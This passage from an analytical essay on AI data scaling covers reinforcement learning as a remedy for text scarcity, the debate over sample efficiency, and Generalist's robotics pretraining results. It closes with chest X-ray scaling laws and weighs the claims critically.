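Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning to relieve the shortage of text, because a model's own successful solutions can serve as training data. The amount of training can then grow faster than the data people provide. This works best if the model has already learned most of what it needs from text. The experiments with a single training problem and with random rewards support that view for mathematics, at least for the Qwen models.

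The opposing argument is that skills trained on mathematics and code don't carry over well to other work, so reinforcement learning will need a broad training stage of its own. Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil made this case in a 2025 essay for Mechanize, their startup, which builds simulated work environments for training AI and would profit if they are right. They compared current methods to those used before GPT-3, when developers finetuned each language model for one narrow task. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a prompt because its training text was varied. By analogy, they expected a model to adapt quickly to new jobs only after training in thousands of different environments, on tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total.

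Their argument in effect applies the shared-data version of the principle to actions instead of text. It's plausible, because most training text describes the results of work and leaves out the many small decisions behind them. But the estimate of 10,000 years is based on an analogy with the scale of language pretraining, not on a measured learning curve. A better test would be to train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then give each the same small number of attempts in a new one. If success in the new environment kept rising with the number of training environments, broad training would be worthwhile. If it levelled off early, text pretraining and a modest amount of practice might be enough.

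### Does poor sample efficiency delay general AI?

A related dispute is about learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that employees are valuable largely because they learn from a few corrections and remember them for months. Language models can use a correction while it remains in the prompt, but their weights don't change. Patel therefore expected general AI to arrive later than the models' test scores suggested. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* connects this concern to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Big World" thesis that no fixed training set can cover everything a useful system will encounter.

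A model may need many more examples than a person to learn a job, but it has to learn the job only once because its developer can copy it. Suppose a person needs 100 examples and a model needs 10,000, at $50 each. The model's training data costs $500,000, which is $5 per worker if 100,000 people do the same job and $50,000 per worker if ten people do it. The developer also has to pay for data again whenever the job changes.

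Poor sample efficiency is therefore a much smaller obstacle for common, stable jobs than for rare or changing ones. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how much work is of each kind. The recent rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores weakens the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar situations at all, but it doesn't show that they can accumulate experience over months. If more pretraining also reduces the number of examples needed to adapt a model, it will gradually become practical to train models for rare jobs too. The strongest claims that pretraining has this effect come from robotics.

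### Robotics

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, so their developers have to collect data on physical movements. Generalist AI, an American company, has published three sets of results on how such data scales. All are the company's own claims, and Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the company announced its latest model without independent validation.

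Generalist pretrained its first model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports that, with the amount of task data fixed, the error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. More pretraining raised the success rate with only 5.6 hours of task data, but the best results also used all 550 hours, so pretraining replaced only some of the task data.

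In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, a model pretrained without robot data on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore as they worked. The company says about an hour of robot data per task was then enough to reach very high success rates.

| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
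| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

If these results hold up, the transfer gap from human to robot movements is smaller than one might have feared. But GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, so the improvement over GEN-0 is not all due to pretraining. The company also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

Half a million hours of pretraining spread over 1,000 tasks is 500 hours per task, far more than the one hour collected for the task itself. Spread over a million tasks, it is half an hour per task. Pretraining therefore seems easier to justify for a company that hopes to serve every factory than for a single factory, because the company can spread the hours over more tasks.

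The newest claim is the closest to few-shot learning. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks after the model saw one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. The rate was 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations). Demonstrations recorded in a simulator also worked on some tasks, although the pretraining data contained no simulations.

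The company's results don't establish a threshold, though it concludes that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible." Each task is scored as either a success or a failure, which can make steady progress look sudden. The success rates of 59% and 83% also come from different methods, one using a prompt and the other training, so they aren't points on the same learning curve.

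Generalist also doesn't report a success rate without any demonstration, so we can't tell how much the model learned from the demonstration. Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. That resembles prompting a language model to do a task it has already learned. Adapting robots this way would make them much easier to use for ordinary handling tasks, but we still don't know how much data a robot would need for a skill unlike anything in its pretraining.

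### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging is short of data for a different reason. Hospitals hold millions of images, but privacy rules and the cost of expert labels make them hard to combine. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked how much one institution could gain from its own images. They continued pretraining two existing medical image models, one CLIP-type and one DINOv2-type, on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from a single institution.

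For some tasks, 30,000 images were enough for the two models to outperform openly available ones. That is less than 1% of the full collection, and many large hospitals could supply that many. But both models had already been trained on other data, so the result applies to adapting a model, not to training one from scratch. A model could also outperform the open models without being accurate enough for use with patients.

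The best pretrained model depended on the task, so a single forecast for radiology would miss differences between tasks. The CLIP-type model gained more from extra data on tasks about medical findings, such as signs of disease. The DINOv2-type model was stronger on tasks about tubes and lines inserted in patients, where the features have to follow a long, thin object across the image.

The CLIP-type model also did better when Ilse and colleagues trained it on structured labels as well as written reports. The cheapest way for a hospital to improve its model may therefore be to extract more information from the scans it already has. Hospitals have this option because earlier developers paid for the general pretraining. In a field where nobody has done so, the first entrant would need far more than 30,000 images.
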